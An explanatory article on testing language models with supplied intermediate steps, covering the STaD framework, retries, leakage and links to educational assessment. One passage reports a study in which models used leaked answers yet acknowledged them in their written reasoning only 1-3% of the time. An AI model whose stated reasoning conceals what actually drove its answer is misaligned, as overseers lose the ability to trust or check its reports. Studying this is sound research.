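# Testing whether a task is within a model's reach by supplying the intermediate steps

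## What is a guided test, and what is it meant to decide?

In a guided test, an evaluator gives an AI model a task that takes several steps, with some of the intermediate steps already worked out in the question, and the model completes the rest. Evaluators use these tests when a model has failed the task unaided, meaning with no steps supplied. A wrong final answer shows little about where the model went wrong, and a guided test can narrow that down. Some researchers also use the result to judge whether the task is within the model's reach at all.

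A school arithmetic problem shows the procedure. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest at the farmers' market for $2 each. How much does she earn a day? The solution takes an addition (3 + 4 = 7 eggs used), a subtraction (16 − 7 = 9 eggs left) and a multiplication (9 × $2 = $18). *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem to introduce a testing framework called Scaffolded Task Design. In its hypothetical example, a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, gets the original problem wrong. The evaluator adds to the question that Janet uses 7 eggs a day, and the model still gets it wrong. When the evaluator also adds that 9 eggs remain for sale, the model answers $18.

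The minimum scaffolding level, k, is the smallest number of supplied steps a model needs to reach the right answer. Here k is 2; for a model that solves the problem unaided, k is 0. An evaluator would conclude that the multiplication is not the obstacle, since the model managed it once it had the 9. A weakness in addition can't fully explain the failure either, because the model still failed when given only the 7. The subtraction is therefore the likely obstacle. An and colleagues conclude more narrowly that the model cannot do the subtraction in combination with the multiplication. It might work out 16 − 7 correctly as a separate question and still go wrong when it has to subtract, keep the result and multiply. The test also doesn't show that the model can do the addition, which it never had to perform in the version it got right.

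The simplest interpretation of such tests is that a task is learnable if the model succeeds with help and out of reach if it doesn't. An and colleagues draw both conclusions. They write that successes with scaffolding "demonstrate that these tasks are learnable", and they classify a task as intractable if a model fails it even when the prompt contains every step but the last. In the egg problem, a model would fail in this way if it were told that 9 eggs remain, at $2 each, and still did not arrive at $18.

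### Forms of help

The text that a user or evaluator gives a language model is its prompt, and help can enter the prompt in several forms. For the egg problem they might look like this:

- A solved step states a result: Janet uses 7 eggs a day.
- A plan sets out the order of the work without any results: add up the eggs she uses, subtract the total from 16, multiply what is left by the price.
- Sub-questions divide the problem and leave every part to the model: how many eggs does Janet use, and how many does that leave?
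- Partial code suits tasks whose answer is a program. The evaluator writes the opening lines, which might compute the eggs used, and the model writes the remainder.

These take different work off the model. A plan tells it what to do but leaves it all the arithmetic. A solved step does some of the arithmetic and also reveals part of the plan, since stating that Janet uses 7 eggs shows that the 3 and the 4 should be added. "Hint" is a loose term for any partial help, even just the name of a useful concept. Leakage is help that gives away the answer, so that success no longer shows the ability under test. A prompt stating that Janet earns $18 leaves nothing to test, and one stating that she earns 9 times $2 leaves almost nothing.

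"Scaffolding" means the supplied steps. Programmers also use the word for the software that lets a model run tools and act on a computer. "Agent software" is a less confusing name for that.

### Repeated attempts and further training

Language models usually pick each next piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. An evaluator can remove the randomness by making the model always take the most probable piece, a setting called greedy decoding. An and colleagues used this setting, so each model gave one repeatable answer to each version of a question.

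The alternative is to leave the randomness in and sample many answers. The usual score is then pass@n, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and so

pass@n = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@10 of about 18% and a pass@100 of about 87%. An evaluator who looks at a single answer will most likely record a failure, just as for a model that never succeeds. Whether the 2% model "can" solve the problem depends on how many attempts count and, in practice, on whether anyone can pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. Even a hundred failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to about 3%.

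Sampling and prompting don't change a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that its behaviour depends on. To change the weights, developers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired output, such as word problems with their solutions. If the examples include the correct intermediate results as well as the final answer, the method is called intermediate supervision.

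Reinforcement learning does not require worked solutions. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the kinds of output that were marked right more probable. The method depends on occasional success. If a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, training can reinforce those. If every attempt fails, all the marks are the same, so there is no basis for reinforcing one attempt over another. Some researchers therefore add hints during training, hoping the model will later succeed without them.

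### Senses of "learnable" and "beyond reach"

"Learnable" can mean that a model solves the task now, with help in the prompt, or that it would solve the task unaided after further training. A guided test directly tests the first. The imagined egg model answers $18 when the prompt contains the 9, but it fails again without the 9 because its weights haven't changed. The claim that training would enable it to solve the original problem is a prediction, and checking it requires training the model.

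An and colleagues note that higher scores under scaffolding do not reflect improved capability. But the term "learnable" suggests a forecast about training, and they go on to recommend training on the combinations of skills that their tests identify. The forecast may well be right in many cases. It could fail where the supplied steps contained the hard part of the task, because success with them is little evidence of how well the model would handle that part after training. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model may fail despite the help because of something trivial, such as an unfamiliar answer format, that a little fine-tuning would fix.

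"Beyond reach" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the model does not solve the task now, under the conditions tried, such as the wording, the amount of help and the number of attempts. A stronger claim is that this model would still fail after any further training that developers could reasonably give it. The strongest is that no model of the same kind could do the task, however it was trained.

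A guided test directly tests only the claim about present conditions. Evidence about further training has to come from training runs, and even a failed run is mainly evidence against the data and method its designers chose. Showing that a whole kind of model has a limit takes an argument about its design, normally a mathematical one.

The wording of results often blurs these differences. An and colleagues describe some tasks as "fundamentally intractable", but their own results count against reading this as a claim about what language models can ever do. On 61 time-calculation problems that all required the same combination of skills, Llama-3.2-3B failed 59% even when given every step but the last. Qwen2.5-3B, a language model of about the same size, failed under 2%, so most of the Llama model's failures were not due to a limit on small language models in general.

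### Origins in educational psychology

The idea of judging learners by what they can do with help is much older than language models. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who died in 1934, objected to tests that counted only what a child did alone. Vygotsky (2017), the English translation of *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, describes two children who both test at a mental age of seven. With leading questions, examples and demonstrations, one solves problems two years above that level and the other only six months above it. Vygotsky called the gap between solo and guided performance the zone of proximate development, though most English writers say "proximal". Guided tests of AI models still rely on his prediction that what a child can do with adult help today, it will be able to do alone tomorrow. He reasoned that a child can go beyond its own level by imitating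 others, but only within limits, so success with guidance points to abilities that are already forming. This assumes that the learner keeps developing, which a language model with fixed weights does not do.

The word "scaffolding" entered the field four decades later, in *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976). The paper describes how a tutor helped young children build a pyramid-shaped wooden puzzle. The tutor handled the parts that were initially too hard and left the rest to the child, who could then complete a task "which would be beyond his unassisted efforts". Roy Pea, an education researcher who was a doctoral student in Bruner's laboratory at the time, stresses in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (2004) that the support was temporary. He notes that a parent who kept it up after the child could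 cope alone would seem strange. Pea also complains that researchers have stretched the term until its meaning is unclear.

Scaffolding in this tradition was a way of teaching, and the evidence for one well-known rule about it has weakened. In a 1978 study with eight children in each group, Wood and two other colleagues reported that children did far better when the tutor gave more help after each failure and less after each success. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, describes a 2025 replication by Nienke Smit and colleagues with 285 children, in which that rule worked no better than the other teaching methods. The replication compared kinds of help, so it doesn't show whether the amount of help a child needs is a useful measurement.

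*Dynamic assessment* (Campione and Brown, 1985) addresses how to measure the help a child needs. In the graduated-prompt tests that Campione, Brown and their colleagues developed, a child who answers wrongly receives a prewritten hint, then a more explicit one after each further wrong answer. The child's score is the number of hints needed, and a lower score is better. The minimum scaffolding level is similar to this score but uses solved steps instead of hints.

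Researchers have since found that such scores generally predict later learning, though often modestly. *Can We Get Better Assessment From A Tutoring System*, by Feng and Heffernan, reports that in early work by Campione's group, the hint-based score correlated at 0.60 with how much children gained between a test before teaching and one after it, compared with 0.45 for a conventional ability score. Squaring these correlations shows that the hint-based score accounted for about 36% of the variation in gains and the ability score for about 20%.

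Feng and Heffernan used records from 1,392 pupils who had worked with an online mathematics tutor, which offered hints or broke a problem into sub-questions when a pupil went wrong. They tried to predict each pupil's end-of-year state test score from 40 minutes of work, with and without the data on help. Including those data raised the share of variation in scores explained from 17% to 24% in one school year and from 38% to 43% in the next, even though pupils got through half as many main problems or fewer because the help took up part of the 40 minutes. But when the researchers tested the first year's formula on pupils whose data they had not used to fit it, including the help data reduced the average error only from 9.0 points to 8.7, a difference that was not statistically significant.

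*Dynamic assessment as a predictor of reading development* (Dixon, Oxley and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 18 studies that tested children with some form of help or teaching and measured their reading later. Tests of how children handled speech sounds and decoded words explained between 1% and 21% of the variation in growth in word-reading accuracy beyond what conventional tests explained. The review pools tests that count hints with tests that teach a skill and then retest it, so these figures do not isolate the value of counting hints. It also cites a 2008 review by Caffrey and others of 24 studies, which found that scores from tests with help and from conventional tests correlated about equally well with later achievement, though the tests with help still added some information of their own.

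These studies could test Vygotsky's prediction because the researchers went back to the same children after months of schooling. To run the equivalent test on language models, researchers could record how much help each model needs on a set of tasks, train all the models the same way, and see whether the ones that needed less help gained more.

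## How is a guided test built and scored?

A person could write the guided versions of the egg problem by hand in a few minutes, but doing this for thousands of problems requires automation. In Scaffolded Task Design (STaD), An and colleagues at IBM Research therefore use language models for nearly all the work. A teacher model writes the test, a target model takes it, and a judge model checks whether each answer matches the correct one.

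### Writing the variants

A guided test starts with a benchmark, a published set of problems with known answers. The teacher splits each problem into K steps and solves each step. Every step should be a single calculation or deduction, and the last one has to produce the final answer.

One example in the teacher's instructions concerns Josh, who buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs. The repairs raise the value of the house by 150%. How much profit does he make? The solution takes four steps:

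1. Add the price and the repairs to get his total spending, $130,000.
2. Take 150% of $80,000 to get the increase in value, $120,000.
3. Add the increase to the original value to get the new value, $200,000.
4. Subtract his spending from the new value to get the profit, $70,000.

The teacher next writes K − 1 scaffolded variants of the problem, where variant j has the first j steps already solved. The house problem has four steps, so it has three variants. The second variant states that Josh spent $130,000 in total, that the value of the house rose by $120,000 and that it was originally $80,000. The model still has to work out the new value and the profit. Together, the variants supply every step except the last, whose result is the answer.

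The teacher rewrites the problem instead of adding notes at the end. The second variant leaves out the 150% and the $50,000, so solving it no longer requires working out how to use them.

Finally, the teacher answers all its own variants, and An and colleagues keep the problem only if every answer is correct. This should catch most errors in the supplied steps. For example, if the teacher took 150% of the full $130,000 and wrote that the value rose by $195,000, the variant would lead to a profit of $145,000 instead of $70,000, and they would drop the problem.

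### Computing the minimum scaffolding level

The target model first attempts every original problem. Where it fails, it receives all the variants of that problem, each as a separate prompt. For these problems, the minimum scaffolding level is

k = min { j : Cons(p⁽ʲ⁾, a) = 1 }, with j running from 1 to K − 1

Here p⁽ʲ⁾ is the target's answer to the variant with j solved steps, and a is the correct answer. Cons equals 1 if the judge finds the two equivalent and 0 if it does not. Every problem then has one of three outcomes:

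- k = 0: the model solves the problem unaided.
- k > 0: the model fails unaided but solves at least one variant.
- k = −1: the model fails unaided and fails every variant. An and colleagues call such a problem intractable for that model.

More help does not guarantee success. A model might solve the variant with one supplied step but fail those with two and three. Its k would still be 1, because k is the lowest level at which the model succeeded.

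Because the steps are supplied in a fixed order, k can overstate how many results a model needs when some steps don't depend on each other. Suppose a model can add up Josh's spending but can't work out the 150% increase. It fails the original problem, still fails when given the $130,000 he spent, and succeeds when also given the increase. Its k is 2, although it needed only the second result. An and colleagues acknowledge that adding steps cumulatively makes it harder to trace a failure to a single skill, but they accept this because they mainly want to know how skills work in combination.

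### Results for six small models

An and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, two from each of the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Granite 3.3 families. The teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model.

The problems came from three benchmarks. ToT Arithmetic, from the Test of Time collection, covers calculations with dates, durations and schedules. GSM8K contains school word problems, including the one about Janet's eggs, and Math-Hard contains competition-level mathematics.

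| Benchmark | Problems before filtering | Problems kept | Average number of steps | Unaided accuracy of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToT Arithmetic | 1,850 | 1,448 | 4.6 | 18–46% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,176 | 3.9 | 78–94% |
| Math-Hard | 1,324 | 773 | 5.5 | 25–46% |

To measure the gain from help, An and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the target solved the original or any of its variants. Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks, and least on GSM8K, where the models had little room to improve. On ToT Arithmetic, Granite-3.3-8B solved 470 of the 1,448 problems unaided, and a follow-up experiment used 616 problems that it had solved only with help. If those 616 are all the problems it solved only with help, its accuracy rose from 32% to about 75%.

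This scoring method somewhat favours the guided condition. The model has one attempt at the original problem, but an average ToT problem has between three and four variants, and a right answer to any of them counts, so the model has more chances to succeed by luck with help than without. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the gain, since the Granite model solved only 13% of the 616 problems when the researchers replaced the supplied values with placeholders.

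An and colleagues then examined which skills the models needed help with. The teacher listed the skills for each benchmark, 20 for ToT Arithmetic and Math-Hard and 40 for GSM8K, and assigned every step to one of them. If a model needs the first k steps of a problem, the skills in those steps are the problem's bottleneck. For example, if a model needs the first two steps, and these involve reading a date and adding days to it, those two skills are the bottleneck.

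On ToT Arithmetic, the most frequent bottleneck overall was finding when several people are free and then counting the possible meeting times, which occurred in 49 to 66 problems per model. The next was interpreting dates and times written in ordinary language, with 30 to 59. Other bottlenecks varied more between models. For example, converting units and then calculating with durations was a bottleneck in 17 problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 57 for Llama-3.1-8B. On Math-Hard, the main bottleneck was translating a word problem into algebra (41 to 63 problems per model), and on GSM8K it was using unit rates, such as a price per egg (7 to 35).

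An and colleagues conclude that failures come from early breakdowns in coordinating skills. But their method is biased towards early steps. Whenever k is 1, the bottleneck is the first step by definition, and a word problem often begins with extracting or translating information. If a model makes a mistake in step 3 of the house problem, its bottleneck will also include steps 1 and 2, whether or not it had trouble with them.

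Bottleneck counts also don't reliably show which model is weaker, because a problem is counted only if the model eventually solves it with help. Granite-3.3-8B had the highest unaided accuracy on Math-Hard but also the most bottlenecks in translating problems into algebra, possibly because it solved problems with help more often than weaker models did.

Mean k has a similar weakness. An and colleagues treat a higher mean k as a sign of greater difficulty, but their figures match an average over only the problems that a model solved with help. In one group of 12 Math-Hard problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved nine unaided, two with help and one not at all, and its mean k was 2.5. Llama-3.1-8B solved five unaided, five with help and two not at all, and its mean k was 1.0. Judged by mean k alone, the problems were easier for Llama, even though it solved fewer of them both unaided and in total.

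### Testing each skill separately

A simpler way to look for weaknesses is to ask about each step as a separate question. An and colleagues did this too, and calculated each model's accuracy for each skill. They argue that such tests overestimate models' abilities because they don't require models to combine skills.

Some of the results fit this argument. Granite-3.3-8B answered 69% of separate questions about durations correctly and 60% of those about unit conversion, which were among its better scores on ToT Arithmetic. Yet the combination of these two skills was its bottleneck in 53 problems. Skill scores also didn't reliably predict success on whole problems. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 74% across the 15 most common skills and Granite-3.3-2B averaged 62%, but Granite solved 83% of the full problems and Qwen solved 80%.

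Separate questions can also make a model look worse than it is. All six models scored between 11% and 29% on extracting quantities from the text of GSM8K problems, although they solved 78% to 94% of the problems. A model could hardly solve the problems without extracting the quantities, so the low scores more likely come from how the separate questions were worded or marked.

The paper's main evidence that skills interact comes from Qwen2.5-7B on scheduling problems. One problem gives the hours when Brandon and Levi are free, and the model has to find how many half-hour meetings they could hold, starting on the hour or half hour. It must first find when both are free, which here is only 11:00 to 11:30, then work out the possible meetings and count them. When the researchers supplied only the results about overlapping free time, the model succeeded in 22% of cases. When they also supplied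 results about the possible meeting times, it succeeded in 44%.

An and colleagues take the doubling as a sign that failures often come from the interaction between skills rather than from a lack of any one skill. The figures show that help with the overlap was often not enough. But Qwen2.5-7B also did poorly on each skill separately, scoring 18% on overlaps and 29% on counting meeting times. Supplying a second step that the model usually gets wrong would raise its success rate even if the two skills didn't affect each other. To show an interaction, the researchers would need to compare the 44% with the rate expected from the separate scores.

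### Checking the teacher's steps

A value of k means little unless the reader knows how large the steps are. The egg problem had three steps in section 1, but An and colleagues split it into five in an appendix. The first step is to find how many eggs the ducks lay, which the question already states. The next two subtract the three eggs for breakfast and the four for muffins. The fourth is to find how many eggs are left, which is already the result of the third, and the fifth multiplies by the price. A model that succeeds only when given the steps up to the 9 remaining eggs has a k of 2 with the three-step split and 3 with the five-step one.

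The researchers checked the quality of the steps in two ways, one of which was to measure redundancy. They looked for steps with identical answers and found between 4% and 8%, depending on the benchmark. This measure would detect the repeated 9 in the egg problem but not the pointless first step, because no other step has the answer 16.

The other check tested coverage, which is whether the steps contain everything needed to reach the answer. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than any of the targets, received the steps and their results without the original question or the final answer. It worked out the right answer for 99% of problems from ToT Arithmetic and Math-Hard and 88% of those from GSM8K. The steps are therefore mostly sufficient for a strong model, but a small model might have taken different ones, since many mathematics problems have more than one good solution.

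To test how much the results depend on the choice of teacher, An and colleagues repeated the ToT Arithmetic analysis with Opus 4.6 as the teacher. On average, 3.7 of each model's five most frequent bottlenecks were the same under both teachers. All five matched for Granite-3.3-8B, and three matched for half of the models. The number of problems assigned to each bottleneck changed more. For example, interpreting written dates and times was Qwen2.5-3B's bottleneck in 43 problems with the original teacher and 78 with Opus. The broad list of weaknesses is thus fairly stable, but the comparison doesn't show whether a given problem keeps the same k.

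*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared results problem by problem in a similar test. It used three levels of help: none, a list of the steps, and the list with the results filled in. When a second teacher wrote the steps, help either led to a right answer both times or failed both times on 83% to 87% of problems. This doesn't show whether the models needed the same amount of help each time. The design also has safeguards that STaD lacks. Each model had eight attempts at every level, algebra software marked the answers instead of a judge model, and the researchers tried lists of steps from the wrong problem to see whether any list would help.

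Filtering introduces a different bias, because a problem is dropped if the teacher fails any of its variants. An and colleagues checked how this affects difficulty by comparing Granite-3.3-8B's accuracy on the full benchmarks with its accuracy on the problems they kept. Accuracy was higher on the kept problems by 2.3 points for ToT Arithmetic, 2.4 for GSM8K and 9.8 for Math-Hard. They warn that their Math-Hard sample may be easier than the original benchmark.

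The difference is larger when the kept problems are compared with the discarded ones. By the same counts, the Granite model solved 46% of the kept Math-Hard problems and 23% of the discarded ones. On ToT Arithmetic, where An and colleagues consider the bias small, it solved 32% of the kept problems and 22% of the discarded ones. Some discarded problems may have been ambiguous or had wrong answers on file, which would lower any model's score. But the results cover only problems that the teacher could split up and solve reliably, and help might work less often on the others. The need for a reliable teacher also makes it difficult to test the strongest models this way, since no better model is available to teach them. An and colleagues suggest that people could help fill that role.

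### Letting an interviewer choose the help

STaD gives every model the same help in the same order. This works best when a problem has an agreed sequence of steps, each with a checkable result. Programming projects often have no such sequence. Two good programs can divide the work differently, and either can fail for a reason no one predicted.

In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues used a second language model as an interviewer. The interviewer sees a correct solution and gives the model under test small hints about its mistakes. The tasks were 55 programming projects in machine learning and data science from the DevAI benchmark. In one, the model has to write a program that judges the sentiment of tweets. The program must load a particular dataset, clean the text, turn the words into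 numbers, train a classifier and save its accuracy to a file.

The model submits a program and the testing system runs it. The interviewer looks at the output and any error messages, then writes a hint, and the model submits a complete new version. This continues until the interviewer considers every requirement met or the model runs out of rounds.

The score is the share of requirements met, but a requirement counts only if the model has also met the ones it depends on. If a model does everything in the tweet project except clean the text, it scores one out of five, because the last three requirements depend on the cleaning. A single hint about cleaning could raise the score to five out of five, so the gain depends heavily on where in the project the mistake was.

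An interviewer can respond to the specific mistake a model makes. In a spam-detection project, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a program that looked for a column called "Category", but the column was called "Spam/Ham". The interviewer pointed this out. A fixed ladder would probably have supplied the whole data-loading step, and the evaluator would have learned less about what the model could do by itself.

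The disadvantage is that different models receive different help, and its quality depends on the interviewer. Expert annotators rated hints from 1 to 5 on whether they were useful without giving away more than necessary. Hints from GPT-4.1-mini averaged 4.32 and those from GPT-4o-mini 3.48. With GPT-4o-mini as the interviewer, most models improved only marginally, so weak hints could explain a poor result. Rontogiannis and colleagues also note that hints from a single interviewer may still suit some models better than others.

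An interviewer can also give too much away. The interviewer had instructions to give code from the correct solution to any model that kept repeating a mistake, and to give every model the code for downloading the dataset. All the models improved most on requirements about the dataset or the software environment, where the interviewer was most likely to give away answers.

Help can even hurt performance, as when GPT-4.1-mini did worse with GPT-4o-mini's hints than on its own. Rontogiannis and colleagues attribute this to both the weak hints and the model's difficulty in using feedback over several rounds. STaD would not detect such an effect, because the models it tests receive help only with problems they have already failed, so their accuracy can't be lower with help than without it.

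A compromise is to let the hints adapt but fix how much each may reveal. Le, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) do this for faulty programs in *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback*. They point out that with unrestricted hints, a model may get the decisive clue early in one run and only vague advice in another, so its score partly measures the feedback. Their scale has six levels, the lowest of which describes only the symptom, for example that the output is too large. The next three identify the kind of input that causes the failure, then what the program fails to keep track of, then the part of the code that is probably at fault. The top two explain the missing idea and how to implement it.

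As in Campione and Brown's graduated-prompt tests with children, a model gets a more revealing hint only if it remains stuck. The evaluator can then compare how explicit the help had to be for different models. The comparison is inexact because a language model writes each hint for a specific program, so two hints at the same level may not be equally useful.

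## What does success with help show?

Suppose a model fails a problem unaided, then solves it when the prompt contains the results of the first two steps. The favourable reading is that the model can do the remaining steps in context, so the obstacle was the steps that the evaluator supplied. An and colleagues read their results this way, writing that such a success indicates that "the original failure was due to missing intermediate skills".

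If a model succeeds only when given the intermediate steps, its inability to produce those steps may have been the obstacle. But it could also succeed because it has fewer steps left to get wrong, because it has had more attempts, or because the prompt gives away the answer. Even if the missing steps were the obstacle, they may have contained nearly everything that made the task hard.

### A shorter chain

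Help raises accuracy even for a model that is equally good at every step. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t. For a five-step problem and a model that is 90% reliable at each step, this gives:

| Steps supplied | Steps left | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.9^5 ≈ 59% |
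| 2 | 3 | 0.9^3 ≈ 73% |
| 4 | 1 | 90% |

With help, accuracy rises by 31 points, even though the model isn't especially weak at any one step. On any single problem, the minimum scaffolding level (the least help the model needs to solve it) would reflect where the model happened to make a mistake.

A model that is 98% reliable at four of the steps and 64% reliable at the fifth also solves 59% of problems unaided. Supplying the result of its weak step raises its accuracy to 92%, while supplying the result of any other step raises it only to 60%. For the model that is 90% reliable at every step, supplying any one result raises accuracy to 66%. An evaluator can therefore tell the two models apart by supplying the result of one step at a time and comparing how much accuracy rises.

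This comparison is easiest when the steps don't depend on each other. In the problem about Josh's house, for example, an evaluator could supply either his total spending or the increase in the house's value. When one step builds on another, supplying the later result makes the earlier step unnecessary as well.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on long chains of easy steps. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The prompt contained all the necessary information, and the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. All but the two smallest models almost always got the first total right, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. *LEAD* (2026) describes a similar loss of accuracy on long puzzles,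 even when every step is simple and the prompt contains the solution strategy.

Supplied steps can also make the remaining ones easier. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes in later turns, and the effect grew with the share of wrong totals. Supplying correct intermediate results keeps such errors out of the context, which could help even if the model had no particular difficulty with those steps.

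The effect of earlier mistakes disappeared in models that reason at length before answering. One of these, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps of the running-total task. A shorter chain therefore more plausibly explains success with help in the small models that An and colleagues tested than in the strongest current models, at least on problems with only five or six easy steps.

### Extra attempts

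STaD accepts a correct answer to any variant, so a model that fails a five-step problem gets four more attempts at it, each worded differently. Some of these attempts might succeed regardless of what help the model was given.

The placeholder control gives some idea of how often this happens. An and colleagues tested each model on ToT Arithmetic problems that it had solved only with help. For each problem, they took the variant with the least help that had worked and replaced the supplied values with placeholders. Granite-3.3-8B still solved 13% of its problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 7.6% of its 538, and Llama-3.1-8B solved 14.4% of its 515.

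The researchers compare these figures with 0% for the original problems and 100% for the variants with real values. They chose problems that the model had failed unaided and solved at that level of help, so the selection guaranteed both percentages and only the placeholder results are new measurements.

The placeholder results also cover just one altered prompt per problem, whereas the main test allows several. If each of four altered prompts had an independent 12% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

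1 − (1 − 0.12)^4 ≈ 40%

The assumption of independence probably makes this figure too high, because a model that fails a problem in one wording is likely to fail it in another. The control also left out problems that the model never solved with help, and the 12% might be lower for those.

On the other hand, a model's score with placeholders may be lower than what it could achieve by simply trying again. The second variant of the house problem leaves out the 150%, so no one can calculate the profit if a placeholder replaces the $120,000. Some of the control prompts may have been unsolvable for this reason.

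A more direct control is to repeat the original question without the help. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzling-Bench*, effectively did this with riddles, ciphers and other puzzles from a website where puzzle authors often add hints. They ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 255 puzzles, once with any hints included and once without. On the roughly 40 puzzles that had hints, removing them lowered the models' scores by 10.5 and 15.0 percentage points respectively.

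The other puzzles had no hints, so each model received the same question twice. Overall accuracy on them hardly changed, but 9 to 13 puzzles went from wrong to right and a similar number from right to wrong. The published percentages imply that asking again fixed more than a quarter of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures and about a sixth of Claude Opus 5.5's. An evaluator who retested only the failures with a hint could easily have credited the hint with these successes.

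Comparing help with an equal number of unaided attempts can even reverse the conclusion that the help worked. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small models up to eight chances to correct programs that had failed their tests. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 57% of the tasks on its first attempt, 69% when it could see its failed program and the test results, and 75% when Verma just repeated the original request up to eight times. Seeing its failed program seems to have held the model back, because it tended to write almost the same program again.

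These retries need random sampling, because greedy decoding would repeat the same wrong answer. A fair comparison would use the same amount of randomness for the guided and unaided attempts.

### Leakage

A supplied step can accidentally give away the answer. Many ToT Arithmetic problems ask for the answer in JSON, a structured text format, and the teacher may treat the formatting as the last step. In the problem about when Brandon and Levi can meet, the step before formatting is to count the possible meeting times. A prompt that supplies every step but the last therefore contains the answer, and the model only has to format it.

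This affects some of the successes An and colleagues report. The 61 time-calculation problems that Llama-3.2-3B mostly failed even with help had five steps, the last of which was formatting the answer. The model solved 19 of these only with help, and its mean k was 3.68 out of a possible 4, so at least 13 of the 19 must have required all four supplied steps. In those cases the model succeeded only once the prompt contained the answer, so those successes are not evidence that it could do any of the time calculations.

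The placeholder control used by An and colleagues doesn't separate the effect of scaffolding from leakage, though they argue that it does. Accuracy fell sharply without the real values, but this would happen whether the values had been helping the model work through the task or giving away the answers.

In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) leaked answers to see how models would use them. They gave 100 problems from each of four collections to GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash and asked the models to write out their reasoning. Some prompts attributed an answer to a professor, and others presented it as restricted data that someone had forgotten to remove.

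GPT-4o's accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, was 17.5% unaided. It rose to 70.8% with a correct leaked answer and fell to 10.0% with a wrong one. GPT-4o acknowledged the correct leaked answers in only 3.1% of its responses. On a set of logic problems, correct leaks raised its accuracy from 34% to 69% and Gemini's from 41% to 87%. The models acknowledged leaked answers, right or wrong, 1% to 3% of the time.

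The form of the hint made a large difference. When the professor's supposed answer was a four-operation calculation leading to a wrong result, Gemini's accuracy on GSM-Hard, a set of difficult school-level problems, fell from 68% to 30%. Gemini mentioned these hints in 93% of its responses. GPT-4o solved 79% of the problems in MATH-500, another mathematics collection, with or without wrong leaked answers.

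Both models are well behind current models, which may acknowledge hints at different rates. Still, these results suggest that reading a model's stated reasoning is a poor way to check for leakage. Changing the supplied value is a better test. If an evaluator tells a model that Janet has 8 eggs left to sell instead of 9, the model will answer $16 if it does the multiplication. If it still answers $18, it may have memorised the published answer.

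Partial leaks are harder to judge, because help can narrow the possible answers while also prompting the model to use something it knows. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and supplied only the first token of the correct answer. A token is the unit of text that a model produces at each step, often a word or part of one. Across 16 models, this help corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were longer than one token. But a model told that an Olympic host city starts with "P" might guess Paris without knowing which city hosted the games.

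To separate knowledge from guessing, Sok and colleagues also gave models wrong beginnings, such as "L" for London, that suited the type of question and had about the same probability under the model as the right ones. Llama-3.1-8B changed its original answer about equally often with right beginnings (74% of cases) and wrong ones (78%). However, it continued the right beginning more confidently than the wrong one in 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so it often had some knowledge of the right answer.

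When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned in writing without the extra token and had 16 attempts, it got the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the token had corrected. The figure for the 70-billion-parameter version was 62%. In most of these cases, the token made it easier to reach an answer that the model could already produce occasionally.

### Help that supplies the hard part

Sometimes the hardest part of a problem is choosing how to approach it. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies by OpenAI staff and outside scientists, contains an example from physics. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro to find the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole, which are the transformations that turn any solution into another solution. Lupsasca had recently found them himself,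 in work that the model could not access.

After about five minutes, GPT-5 Pro wrongly answered that there were no symmetries beyond trivial ones. Lupsasca then started a new conversation with a simpler question about the same equation in flat space, with no black hole. The model solved this in about ten minutes. When he repeated his original question in that new conversation, it found the correct symmetries in 18 minutes.

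Lupsasca concludes that "scaffolding mattered". He chose a simpler warm-up problem with the same kind of symmetry as the harder one and left the model to solve it, whereas STaD supplies intermediate results. He had already solved the harder problem, so he knew that there was something to find and which simplification was likely to help. The success is good evidence that GPT-5 Pro could do a difficult calculation, but not that it could have chosen a suitable warm-up by itself.

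Even the importance of the warm-up is uncertain, because Lupsasca reports only one unaided attempt. The successful answer came from a new conversation and took more than three times as long as the failed one. He would have needed to repeat the original question in several new conversations to see whether the model sometimes succeeded without the warm-up.

Another case in the collection shows that longer reasoning can make help unnecessary. Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro an early version of a mathematics paper and asked it to improve the main result. The model got about halfway to the best possible result, which a later version of the paper proves. OpenAI's internal models, which could reason for several hours, derived the best possible result without seeing the early version.

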